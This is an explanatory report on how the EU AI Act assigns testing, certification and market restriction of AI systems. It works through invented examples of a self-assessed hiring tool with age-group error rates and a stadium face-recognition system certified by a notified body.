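# Who decides whether an AI system is too dangerous for the European market: testing, certification and restriction under the EU AI Act

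## How EU law tries to keep dangerous AI off the market

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It bans a small number of uses of AI, sets conditions for selling and using others, and places few requirements on most AI products. It covers any company that supplies AI on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

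The AI Act mostly uses a method taken from the rules for goods such as toys, lifts and electrical equipment, under which the manufacturer declares that its product meets the law and then sells it. For some products, an outside body has to check the declaration first. Public authorities mainly step in once the product is on sale, whereas they must authorise a new medicine before it reaches European patients.

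### The product-safety method

The current version of the method dates from 2008 and is called the New Legislative Framework. According to the European Commission's *New legislative framework* page, it is in effect a template of common definitions and procedures, which the legislature then writes into the law for each kind of product. The Commission lists thirty laws that follow the template, including those on medical devices, drones, fireworks and AI.

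Under the template, the law itself sets only general requirements. The AI Act, for instance, requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, to keep records and to allow human oversight. It leaves it to technical standards to specify how accurate a given program must be and how to measure this. The European standardisation organisations, private bodies in which industry does much of the work, draft these standards at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published the reference of such a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a product that follows it meets the legal requirement the standard covers (the "presumption of conformity"). Following a standard remains voluntary, as the European Parliament (2025) noted in a resolution on the framework. A company that does not follow one has to demonstrate compliance itself by other means.

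This arrangement gives considerable power to the people who write the standards, and the standards are often late. *European product act* (Ashton, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, describes slow delivery and a narrow range of participants as the main complaints. ANEC, which represents consumers in standard-setting, wants a permanent, independent mechanism inside the Commission that could also assess standards against fundamental rights. Industry associations want industry to keep doing the work, but faster. When standards fail to appear, the Commission can in some areas, including under the AI Act, write substitutes called common specifications, but industry is wary of them. The harmonised standards for high-risk AI are also late, which is one reason the rules for such systems do not yet apply.

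Before a product is sold, it goes through a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the requirements. Depending on the product, the manufacturer does this itself or engages a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised for the task. The manufacturer then affixes the CE marking, the two letters found on plugs and toys. According to the European Commission's *The Blue Guide* (2024), a set of slides on the product rules, the marking is the manufacturer's own declaration of conformity, and only the manufacturer can affix it. Many buyers mistake it for an official seal of approval. For AI, the provider (the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name) takes the manufacturer's place. A CE marking on an AI system can therefore be based on a notified body's certificate or solely on the provider's own assessment.

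The last stage is market surveillance, in which national authorities check products on sale. These checks range from reviewing the paperwork to a full laboratory examination. The authorities can order a withdrawal, which stops further supply, or a recall, which for an AI system can also mean disabling it for customers who already use it.

Letting manufacturers vouch for their own products relies heavily on this last stage, where the record is poor. Authorities checked 102 products per million inhabitants in 2024, Ashton reports, up from 82 the year before, but the Commission still judged surveillance insufficient. In spring 2025, authorities examined toys and small electronic devices from four large online marketplaces. They found that 55% broke the rules, and that 84% of those tested in laboratories were dangerous. The authorities had picked goods at particular risk of breaking the rules,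 so these figures do not represent the whole market, and they are not direct evidence about software. They do show that a declaration of conformity can be badly wrong when few people check it.

The framework concentrates on the moment when a product first goes on sale. This is a bigger weakness for AI than for toys, because software can change every week. The Commission raised the problem in its 2022 evaluation because of repaired and recycled goods, which may no longer match what the manufacturer originally assessed. The AI Act addresses it in part through rules on "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not foresee in its first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to collect experience from use and correct faults. It is unclear whether these duties can keep up with a product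 that its maker updates continuously.

### What counts as a risk

The Act imposes stricter rules on AI systems that pose greater risk, which Article 3 defines as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. A spam filter that loses a message now and then causes frequent but trivial harm, whereas a diagnostic program that misses one tumour in ten thousand scans causes rare but potentially fatal harm.

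The definition of risk in Article 3 contains no formula. An insurer would multiply probability by severity, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a million euros would be an expected loss of a thousand euros. Article 3 does not require that calculation, which would be hard to do for many of the harms the Act covers. *Operationalizing 'Risk' as a Legal and Computational Concept*, a research project with Carnegie Mellon University, examines this difficulty: the word "risk" implies quantities, yet the Act also protects fundamental rights, where the judgement is partly qualitative. For example, it is not obvious how to put a number on the severity of an unfair job rejection. For harms without precedent, there are no past frequencies from which to estimate the probability. The definition does not exclude these harms, because it does not require the probability to be measured, but it gives no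 guidance on how to estimate it.

The legislature did much of the weighing in advance by sorting AI systems according to their intended purpose. *Risk levels*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that most systems, such as spam filters, shopping recommendations and computer games, face no rules or very light ones. Some systems must disclose what they are. A chatbot, for example, must identify itself as a machine. At the highest level of risk, the law prohibits certain practices altogether. The legislature added to these a ban, effective from 2 December 2026, on AI that produces child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

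High-risk systems lie between these and are subject to most of the Act's requirements. A system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. The first is through Annex III, which lists sensitive uses in fields such as recruitment, education, biometrics, critical infrastructure, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. The second is through Annex I, which lists existing product laws. AI is high-risk under this route if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party assessment. Lawmakers narrowed this second route in July 2026, so AI that serves only convenience or performance no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. They also moved machinery largely out of the Act, and the Commission must now write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery law.

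A company that sells a program for ranking job applicants starts by looking up the program's intended purpose in a list, rather than by calculating its risk. The company's own instructions, sales material and technical documents determine that purpose. If a system is in a listed field, its provider may still conclude that it poses no significant risk and falls outside the high-risk category, provided that the provider documents and registers that conclusion. Providers therefore have some say over which rules apply to them before any check begins.

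### Systems and models

Sorting by purpose works for finished products but works badly for the large models from which companies now build many of those products. Article 3 defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can go into many different systems. Users interact with an AI system, such as ChatGPT, which adds an interface, instructions and filters to a model. Another firm can build a hiring tool or a tutoring program on the same model. The model's developer cannot name one intended purpose, because its customers will choose most of the purposes later.

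The Act therefore regulates models separately and sorts them by capability. All providers of general-purpose models must document them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Providers of the most advanced models have further duties because of what the Act calls systemic risk, which is a risk specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale through products that depend on the models. The standard rises as the most advanced models improve. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Commission counts among these harms chemical, biological, radiological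 and nuclear incidents, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

The Act applies only part of its product-safety method to general-purpose models. Conformity assessment and CE marking, as the Act defines them, concern AI systems, so no notified body certifies a general-purpose model and no model carries a CE marking. Instead, the provider assesses the model's risks and answers to the Commission. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market, so the rules apply most fully once a model is released.

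### Who decides

Five kinds of decider appear in the Act's procedures, and their powers differ a great deal.

| Decider | What it judges | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Whether its own system or model meets the Act | It can hold back its own product |
| Notified body | Whether a high-risk system that needs an outside check meets the requirements | It can refuse a certificate |
| National market surveillance authority | Whether a system on its national market breaks the rules or endangers people | It can order changes, withdrawal or recall |
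| AI Office, part of the European Commission | Whether general-purpose models and certain AI systems comply | It can demand corrections, fine providers and restrict or withdraw products |
| Courts | Whether an authority acted lawfully | They can overturn the authority's decision |

For most uses listed in Annex III, only the provider assesses the system before sale. At present, biometric systems are the only ones on that list that can require assessment by a notified body. The AI Office supervises frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. It has no separate legal existence because Article 3 provides that every reference to it means the Commission, so it is part of the EU's executive, not an independent agency.

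The amendments of July 2026 expanded the AI Office's role. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), it alone supervises most AI systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also developed the underlying model. It also supervises AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise the rest, including AI in regulated products. The AI Office therefore supervises a chatbot from a company that trains its own model, while a national authority supervises a hiring tool that an unrelated firm builds on the same model. The Act comes closest to official approval before sale when a system under the AI Office needs an outside conformity assessment. The Commission is then responsible for the assessment and must entrust the work to a notified body.

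Companies can challenge the AI Office's decisions before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase a fine. Where national law requires a warrant for an inspection, a national judge can check whether the coercive measures are arbitrary or excessive but cannot review whether the inspection is necessary.

### Which rules apply, and when

The rules for general-purpose models are much further along than those for high-risk systems. Providers of these models have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025 (European Commission, 2025), but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026.

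| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission enforcement of those duties; most transparency rules |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III |
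| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products |

Under the original Act, the rules would have applied to the listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products a year later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing both dates. Its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) explains that member states were late in designating the authorities and assessment bodies, and that companies had no harmonised standards to follow. These reasons have some force, because a company that has to certify itself against requirements as general as robustness needs some account of what would satisfy them, and one that needs a notified body cannot proceed if none exists. The Commission estimated that its whole package would save roughly €297 million to €433 million. It did not produce an impact assessment, arguing that the changes were technical and left no policy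 options worth comparing.

The Commission had wanted to link the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support, but Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates. Companies now know in advance when their duties begin, even if the standards are not ready by then. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) recounts how lawmakers split the AI amendments from a larger digital package and hurried them through so that the new dates would take effect before the old deadline. The amendments took effect six days before that deadline.

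According to its recitals, the European Union's amending regulation eases compliance without reducing the level of protection. That is hard to accept for the period of the delay, because the listed high-risk uses will go sixteen months longer than planned without the Act's requirements, and some products will escape them for longer still. A provider that lawfully puts a type of high-risk system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling that type afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. But a private employer could buy hiring software that first went on sale in November 2027 and use it for years without the provider ever having made the assessment.

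No provider yet has to follow the AI Act's procedure for checking a hiring tool, a face-recognition system or a diagnostic product, and no authority has yet been able to show how strictly it would enforce it. Other laws, such as those on data protection, discrimination and medical devices, continue to apply in the meantime.

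## A hiring tool that its developer approves itself

A hypothetical firm with forty employees writes software for recruiters. Its new program reads the applications for a job, scores each applicant and shows the recruiter a ranked list with a suggested cut-off. The firm trained the program on past applications and wants to sell it across the EU from early 2028, a few weeks after the rules for such systems begin to apply. The firm carries out all the checks before sale itself and decides whether the program passes them.

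### Whether the program is high-risk

The firm first looks at Annex III. Point 4 covers AI intended for recruitment or selection, such as filtering applications and evaluating candidates (see the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The ranking program plainly falls under this point.

Article 6(3) contains the exemption for listed systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they do not materially influence a decision. To use it, a system must meet at least one of four conditions (the recruitment examples are invented):

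- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs into a single file format.
- It improves the result of something a person has already done, such as the wording of a finished interview report.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions for a person to review, such as a recruiter's scores drifting over time.
- It prepares for an assessment, for example by translating applications.

The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, so the firm cannot rely on the last condition by arguing that a ranking merely prepares the recruiter's decision. The Act takes its definition of profiling from the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. That definition includes automated processing of personal data to predict someone's performance at work, so a score for how well an applicant would do the job counts as profiling.

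Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the Commission wanted to drop the duty to register exempted systems in an EU database, but the amended Act keeps it. Authorities can ask to see the provider's written reasons, though nobody has to approve them first. The Commission was due to publish guidelines with practical examples by February 2026, but Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that they were still in draft when the amendments appeared in July.

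### What the firm must test and record

Because the program is high-risk, Articles 9 to 15 apply. Article 9 requires a risk management process for as long as the program is in use. The firm lists the harms that the program could foreseeably cause in normal use and through predictable misuse, such as a recruiter rejecting everyone below the cut-off without opening their applications. The firm reduces these risks through design where it can and handles the rest with safeguards, instructions and training. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". Article 9 does not specify who makes that judgement, so under self-assessment the provider does.

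The firm must also test the program before sale, against metrics and thresholds that it has set in advance. If it set the thresholds after seeing the results, it could choose ones that the program had already met.

Article 10 requires the training and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The firm must also record its assumptions about what the data measure. If it trained the program on past hiring decisions, it assumed that the recruiters chose the right people, and the program may have learned to copy their prejudices.

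The firm must therefore look for bias. To find ethnic bias, it may need to know applicants' ethnicity, which privacy law tightly protects. Article 4a, added in July 2026, allows providers to process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It keeps the safeguards from an earlier provision, including restricting access to the data and deleting it once the work is done.

The other articles mostly concern what the firm must document and give to customers. The technical documentation must contain signed and dated test reports, although small firms may use a simplified form. The program must log its operation automatically. Its instructions must state how accurate it is and what circumstances could make it less accurate. Recruiters must be able to understand its output, override it and stop the program. The design must also help them stay aware that people tend to trust machines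 too readily. Article 15 requires the program to be accurate, robust and secure against attack to an "appropriate" level.

### A test with invented numbers

Suppose the firm tests the program on 2,000 old applications that it did not use in training. Experienced recruiters have marked each applicant as suitable or unsuitable, and the firm treats their judgements as the correct answers. The program shortlists everyone who scores above the cut-off and rejects the rest.

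| | Under 50 | 50 and over | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 800 | 100 | 900 |
| Suitable but rejected | 80 (10%) | 30 (30%) | 110 (12%) |
| Unsuitable applicants | 800 | 300 | 1,100 |
| Unsuitable but shortlisted | 80 (10%) | 10 (3%) | 90 (8%) |
| Accuracy (share sorted correctly) | 90% | 90% | 90% |

If the firm had required an accuracy of at least 85%, the program would have passed, both overall and in each age group. Yet it rejects suitable older applicants three times as often as suitable younger ones. The accuracy figure doesn't reflect this because most of the older applicants in the test were unsuitable, and the program is good at rejecting unsuitable people. If the firm had also required the two rejection rates to differ by no more than 10 percentage points, the program would have failed, because they differ by 20.

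The firm could lower the cut-off for everyone. Suppose the program then rejects 40 suitable younger applicants (5%) and 15 suitable older ones (15%), but shortlists 205 unsuitable people instead of 90. Overall accuracy falls to 87% and the gap shrinks to 10 points, so this version meets both limits. If the minimum accuracy had been 88% and there had been no limit on the gap, the firm would have had to reject the new version and could have sold the old one.

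The test also contains only 100 suitable older applicants, so by the usual statistical margin, the true rate behind the original 30% rejection rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 40%. The firm has to decide whether its limit applies to the estimate or to the worst plausible value.

None of these limits comes from the AI Act, which sets no figure for accuracy or for gaps between groups. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) identifies four choices that the Act leaves largely to the provider: which metrics to use, how to balance them, which data to measure them on and what result is good enough. The paper cites a skin-cancer app advertised as 99.8% accurate. Melanoma is so rare that a program could score about as well by always answering "no melanoma".

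On where to set the limit, they ask whether a program should match the average human or the best one, and whether it replaces an expert or only assists one. They conclude that a uniform threshold cannot work across so many different uses. That is persuasive for high-risk AI as a whole, but less so for a single use such as recruitment, where regulators could at least require every provider to report the same types of error rate for the same groups.

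Annex IV does require the firm to explain why its metrics suit the program and to report accuracy for the groups on which customers will use it. If the firm took "accuracy" in its narrow statistical sense, it could report 90% for both age groups. But the documentation must also cover potentially discriminatory effects, so it should include the rejection rates. A limit that the firm finds acceptable also does not protect it under discrimination law.

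### The missing standards

Two European standardisation organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the harmonised standards for high-risk AI through a joint committee. In January 2026 they were still drafting the standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found no adopted standard that defined an appropriate level of accuracy. In July, recital 2 of the amending regulation still described the standards as delayed.

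A draft standard creates no presumption of conformity, so a firm preparing its assessment in December 2026 should check the Official Journal for published standards. If there are none, it should expect to defend its own methods. ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard, covers how an organisation manages its AI work, so a certificate under it does not show that a particular program complies with the Act.

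The finished standard may not help much either with the hardest question, which is how good the results must be. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to describe how to select metrics, measure them and document the results, but to let the provider set the acceptable level.

The firm can assess itself despite the delay. Under Article 43, providers of hiring tools use internal control whether or not standards exist, whereas a provider of biometric AI needs a notified body if it has no harmonised standards or common specifications to follow.

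### Internal control, step by step

Annex VI, which sets out internal control, takes up less than a page in Osborne Clarke's text. The provider makes three checks:

1. It verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17. This system is the firm's set of written procedures for design, testing, data, incident reports and changes, and it must also specify which managers and staff are responsible for what. It can be simpler in a small firm.
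2. It examines the technical documentation to assess whether the program meets the requirements of Articles 9 to 15.
3. It verifies that the way it designed and developed the program, and its plan for monitoring the program after sale, match the documentation.

Under Annex VI, the firm reviews the records of the tests it should have done during development. It does not have to run new tests, and the staff who built the program may do the review.

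If the firm is satisfied, it draws up an EU declaration of conformity, stating that the program complies with the Act and that the firm issues the declaration under its sole responsibility. A named person signs it, and the firm keeps it and the technical documentation available to the authorities for ten years. The firm then adds the CE marking, which for software can be a digital mark that users can easily reach from the program. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number follows the marking. The hiring tool's marking has no number, so a buyer who checks can tell that no outside body certified the tool.

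Finally, the firm registers itself and the program in the EU database. It submits a description of the program's purpose and logic, the declaration and the instructions for use, but not its test reports. The instructions must state the program's accuracy, but they have to state its performance for particular groups only "when appropriate". An employer reading the entry might learn that the program is 87% accurate without learning how often it rejects suitable older applicants.

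Once it has registered, the firm can start selling without waiting for anyone's approval. An authority that disagrees has to act against a product already on the market.

### What happened when researchers assessed their own system

*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) describes a trial of something similar to internal control on a program that recognises emotions in faces. An art installation had used the original program to change a film's course according to the viewer's expression. The researchers rebuilt it and assessed it with the AI Assessment Catalogue, a detailed questionnaire from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. The catalogue covers fairness, reliability, transparency, human control, security and data protection, but the researchers assessed only reliability and fairness, citing a lack of time.

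The rebuilt program had to distinguish anger, fear, calm and surprise, and did so correctly in 54% of cases. But further testing showed that its confidence in its answers was only about 27%, barely above the 25% it would have had if it considered all four emotions equally likely. The researchers had no information about the age, sex or race of the people in the images, so they could not check for bias.

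The researchers estimated these characteristics with other software, added images and built a larger model. Accuracy rose to 68% and confidence to 79%. The program then passed on both reliability and fairness. It met their minimum accuracy of 60%, and they judged the differences between groups acceptable. Accuracy was nearly 70% for white faces and 62% for African-American ones. For people aged 70 and over, it was only 46%. The researchers left that as a known limitation because they could not find more training images and older people were not the installation's main audience.

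The improvements were real, but the tool's pass depended on limits the researchers had accepted themselves. They do not explain why 60% was enough, or why a gap of almost eight points between racial groups was acceptable. The higher confidence is not clearly a success either, because a program with 79% confidence in its answers but only 68% accuracy is overconfident.

The pass also had no legal effect. The catalogue, which Fraunhofer completed before the Act was final, is not a harmonised standard. Autischer and colleagues did not carry out the Act's formal procedure, which would have required a quality management system, monitoring after sale and a declaration of conformity. A provider would also have to check whether its product is legal, because the Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools except for medical or safety reasons.

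One program from an art installation is weak evidence about commercial hiring tools, but it shows how a review of documentation can miss a serious fault if the developer never ran the test that would have exposed it. Internal control has the same weakness, because the firm reviews documentation it wrote itself.

### When a change requires a new assessment

The firm will probably keep changing its program after the first sale. Under Article 43(4), it must repeat the conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Correcting a spelling mistake in a menu would not count as one, but offering the program to employers for promotion decisions would, because that changes its intended purpose. Replacing the underlying model would also count if the first assessment had not provided for it and the replacement affected compliance, for instance by making the program less accurate for older applicants.

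Systems that continue to learn after sale are an exception. If the firm plans to retrain the program every month on new applications, it can describe the expected changes in its original documentation and explain how it will keep the program compliant. Changes within that plan do not require a new assessment. This is sensible, since a full assessment every month would discourage firms from correcting faults. But the exception also gives firms a reason to describe their plans as broadly as they can, and under internal control no outsider reviews the plan before sale.

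Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that a significant design change also ends the older-product exemption for a program first sold before December 2027. The program must then meet all the high-risk requirements, including the conformity assessment.

### Whether developers should judge their own products

Cost is the most obvious argument for self-assessment. An outside assessor would have to learn how the program works, examine its data and perhaps repeat its tests, and a firm of forty people would have to pay for this. Certificates for the uses in Annex III last at most four years, so the expense would recur. Notified bodies are also scarce, and requiring certificates for every hiring tool, exam-marking program and credit-scoring system could delay useful products for reasons unrelated to their quality.

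The developer also knows its product best, including where the training data came from and which kinds of application the program handles badly. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that outsiders find the developer's choices harder to assess, partly because they have limited access and resources. Like the developer, an outside assessor would have no official accuracy figure to work from.

Supporters can add that the firm remains liable, which gives it a reason to look for mistakes if it expects to be held responsible for them. It has signed a declaration under its sole responsibility, and breaches of the high-risk requirements can bring fines of up to €15 million.

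The objection is that the firm chooses the test, sets the limit and judges the result, and it profits if its program passes. A dishonest firm could exploit this, but even an honest one might settle on a limit of 10 points because its program can meet 10 but not 5. Someone with no stake in the sale would be more likely to question that choice.

Liability is a weaker safeguard in recruitment than in many other fields because the worst errors are hard to see. Employers notice the unsuitable people whom the program shortlists, but they never meet the suitable ones it rejects. Rejected applicants see only their own refusals and cannot tell whether they are part of a pattern. In the invented test, customers would complain about the 205 unsuitable people on their shortlists. The easiest response would be to raise the cut-off again, and the program would go back to rejecting 30% of suitable older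 applicants.

For hiring tools, this makes the objection stronger than the defence. Outside certification of every tool may still cost more than it is worth, but someone other than the developer should at least see the error rates for each group before a tool is sold. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, the Act lets the Commission require assessment by notified bodies for hiring tools and the other listed uses that now rely on internal control. The Commission must first consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether enough notified bodies are available. It will have little direct evidence of how well internal control works before December 2027, when providers must begin to use it.

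## A face-recognition system that needs an outside certificate

A second invented firm makes software that compares the faces of people entering a football stadium with photographs of banned supporters. When the software finds a likely match, it alerts a steward, who decides whether to stop the person. The firm wants to sell it from early 2028 to private stadiums in countries whose laws permit this use. The firm may first have to convince a notified body that the software meets the Act's requirements.

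### When the firm can still approve itself

Point 1 of Annex III covers remote identification, emotion recognition and the sorting of people by sensitive characteristics such as ethnicity. The stadium software counts as remote identification because it picks people out of a crowd without their active involvement. An airport gate that only checks whether a traveller is the person in her passport falls outside this point.

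For these systems, Article 43(1) makes the procedure depend on technical standards. The conditions on the European Commission's page about the article work out as follows:

| Situation | Procedure |
|---|---|
| The firm has fully applied the harmonised standards or, where applicable, the Commission's common specifications | The firm chooses between internal control and a notified body |
| Neither standards nor common specifications are available | Notified body |
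| Standards exist, but the firm has applied none of them or only part | Notified body |
| Only common specifications exist, and the firm has not applied them | Notified body |
| The Commission has published a standard with a restriction | Notified body, for the restricted part only |

The firm may need a notified body even after the first of the late standards appear. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists seven main drafts, on subjects that include risk management, bias, accuracy and cybersecurity. A firm that followed six of them but measured bias by its own method would not qualify for internal control. Article 43 does not cover the case where only some of the seven are ready. On a cautious reading, the firm would still need a notified body, because the available standards would not cover every requirement.

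### What the notified body examines

The outside assessment follows Annex VII. The notified body first reviews the firm's quality management system, the written procedures that a provider checks for itself under internal control. The firm submits these procedures, a list of the AI systems they cover and the technical documentation for each system. The body decides whether the procedures meet Article 17 and gives its reasons. If the firm later wants to change the procedures, it must tell the body, which decides whether the changed version still meets the requirements or needs reassessment.

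The body also examines the technical documentation for the stadium software. Suppose that, according to the documentation, the software recognises 90% of banned supporters and wrongly flags one in a thousand other visitors. If 40,000 people attend a match and 20 of them are banned, the software will raise 18 correct alerts and about 40 false ones. More than two-thirds of the people it flags will not be banned.

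The false alerts may also affect some groups more than others. If 4,000 of the visitors belong to an ethnic minority and receive 20 of the 40 false alerts, the software wrongly flags one in 200 of them, compared with one in 1,800 of everyone else. This might not show up in the documentation if the firm tested the software mainly on well-lit portraits of white men.

Under Annex VII, the notified body can have full access to the training and test data, including remotely, where its work requires it. It can also require the firm to provide more evidence or run further tests, such as a trial on footage from stadium entrances at night with separate results for each ethnic group. If the body is not satisfied with the firm's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself.

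Getting access to the trained model, including the numerical values that determine its behaviour, is much harder. The body must first exhaust all other reasonable ways of checking the system and then submit a reasoned request, and trade secret law still applies. The body has little need for this access when measuring false alerts, because it can feed images to the software and count the errors, but the access is more important for understanding why the software makes them.

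The body still has to decide whether 40 false alerts per match are acceptable. It has no stake in the sale but, like the developer of the hiring tool, it has no official limit to apply.

### The certificate and how the firm can lose it

If the software meets the requirements, the body issues a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate", which contains its conclusions and any conditions. The firm can then sign its declaration of conformity, add the CE marking and register the software. It must upload a copy of the certificate to the EU database, so a stadium can check what the body certified.

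The certificate lasts at most four years, and the body can extend it only after a reassessment. In the meantime, the body audits the firm periodically. It may visit the premises where the firm develops the software and may test the software again.

The stadium firm must also tell the body about any planned change that could affect compliance or the software's intended purpose. The body then decides whether the change requires a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. The developer of the hiring tool, by contrast, decides for itself whether a new version is a substantial modification. Because software changes so often, the body's review of changes may be a more important safeguard than the first examination.

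If the software does not meet the requirements, the body must refuse the certificate and give detailed reasons. If the problem is the training data, for instance because they contain too few dark-skinned faces, the firm must retrain the software before applying again.

A firm that expects a refusal might look for a more lenient notified body. Annex VII makes this harder by requiring the firm to declare in writing that it has not submitted the same application to another body. Notified bodies must also inform each other of the certificates they refuse. The firm can still change its software and apply elsewhere, but the second body should know about the first refusal.

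If the body later finds that the software no longer complies, it must restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate, unless the firm corrects the problem by a deadline the body sets. The body must respond proportionately and give reasons.

Article 44 requires an appeal procedure against a notified body's decisions, including decisions to issue a certificate. It does not specify who hears the appeal, and it leaves unclear whether only the firm can appeal or also those who oppose the certificate, such as a supporters' group that considers the software unfair.

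### Who authorises and supervises notified bodies

Each member state must have a notifying authority, which assesses organisations that want to become notified bodies, authorises them and monitors their work. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Notification* page explains that the name refers to the official message in which the authority tells the Commission and the other member states that it has verified and designated a body. They have two weeks to object if the body has an accreditation certificate, or two months if it has proved its competence in another way. If anyone objects, the Commission decides.

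Accreditation is a national accreditation body's formal confirmation that an organisation is competent. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) report in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that the European association of these bodies recommends EN ISO/IEC 17065, a standard for product certifiers, for work under Annex VII. The association chose this standard because the Annex VII procedure includes an assessment of the product's documentation as well as an audit of the company.

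A body's designation covers only certain kinds of AI. Annex XIV, added in July 2026, has separate codes for remote identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition, so a body designated only for emotion recognition could not certify the stadium software.

If a notified body no longer meets the rules, the notifying authority must restrict, suspend or withdraw its designation. The authority must also make the body suspend or withdraw any certificates it should not have issued. The Commission can also investigate, and can withdraw the designation itself if the member state fails to act.

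When a notified body loses its designation, the certificates it properly issued can remain valid for nine months if the national authority confirms that the systems pose no risk and another notified body takes responsibility for them. The national authority can extend that period. This protects providers who did nothing wrong, but it relies on the authority to distinguish sound certificates from bad ones.

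Member states have considerable freedom in how they organise supervision. In Cyprus, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commissioner of Communications is both the notifying authority and the market surveillance authority. The same office therefore authorises the certifiers and checks the products they certify.

### Who pays, and how independent the bodies are

The provider normally chooses and pays the notified body. The Commission arranges the assessment instead when it supervises a system because the same provider developed the underlying model. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the Act for entrusting assessments to private bodies that have contracts with the companies they assess. A body that refuses many certificates may lose customers to one that refuses fewer.

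The Act's independence rules are meant to limit this conflict. According to Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act, a notified body must be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Its managers and assessors may not help design, develop or market high-risk AI. The body may not offer consultancy that could compromise its judgement, so it could not advise the stadium firm on how to pass and then assess the firm's system.

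A notified body must also have enough permanent experts of its own to judge the work it gives to subcontractors, and it remains fully responsible for that work. It can use a subcontractor only if the provider agrees, which protects the provider's secrets but also gives the provider some influence over who assesses it.

These rules prevent a body from owning a share in a product or helping to build it, but the body still has an interest in keeping a paying customer. Notifying authorities would have to counter that interest by examining individual assessments and withdrawing designations from lenient bodies. A public fund that paid the bodies, or an authority that assigned them to providers, would address the conflict more directly.

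### How many there are

The available evidence from 2026 does not show how many notified bodies the member states had designated under the Act by the end of the year, but progress was slow. In March, the German testing company DEKRA (2026) announced that it had become the first accredited certification body for biometric AI under the Act. The Dutch Accreditation Council had accredited it for all three kinds of system in point 1 of Annex III. DEKRA described itself as authorised to carry out conformity assessments, but accreditation alone does not make it a notified body. A notifying authority must also designate it, and the Commission and the other member states must have the chance to object.

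In July, national arrangements for conformity assessment were still delayed, according to the recitals of the EU's amending regulation. The Commission must keep a public list of notified bodies and the activities each may carry out. The stadium firm should check this list before it plans a launch.

If the rules begin to apply in December 2027 without standards, common specifications or notified bodies, the firm will have no ordinary way to start selling lawfully, however good its software is. A competitor that put a similar system on the market a month earlier could keep selling it to private stadiums under the exemption for older products. The firm would therefore have a reason to launch before its software had to be assessed.

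### When the customer is the police or a migration authority

If the firm adapts its software for the police, it can no longer choose its assessor. Under Article 43(1), a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body when a law enforcement, immigration or asylum authority will use the system. For systems used by EU institutions, the European Data Protection Supervisor takes this role.

This exception removes the commercial relationship between certifier and provider. It also keeps sensitive information about police work within the public sector, which may be one reason it exists. But the authority that certifies the software may later have to investigate it as a product on the market. If the software turns out to be faulty, the authority might have to admit that it was wrong to certify it.

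The exception also applies only when the provider goes through Annex VII, so a firm that had fully applied the harmonised standards could still approve its own face-recognition system for the police. Many other police uses never involve an outside assessor. For example, a program that estimates whether someone will reoffend falls under point 6 of Annex III, so its provider uses internal control.

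Even when the software is certified, Article 26 generally requires the police to request authorisation to search recorded footage for a particular suspect. They must make the request beforehand or within 48 hours, to a judicial authority or to an administrative authority whose decision is binding and subject to judicial review. They do not need authorisation to make an initial identification of a potential suspect from objective facts directly linked to the offence. The police also may not rely on a match alone to take a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone.

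### Using a system before its assessment is complete

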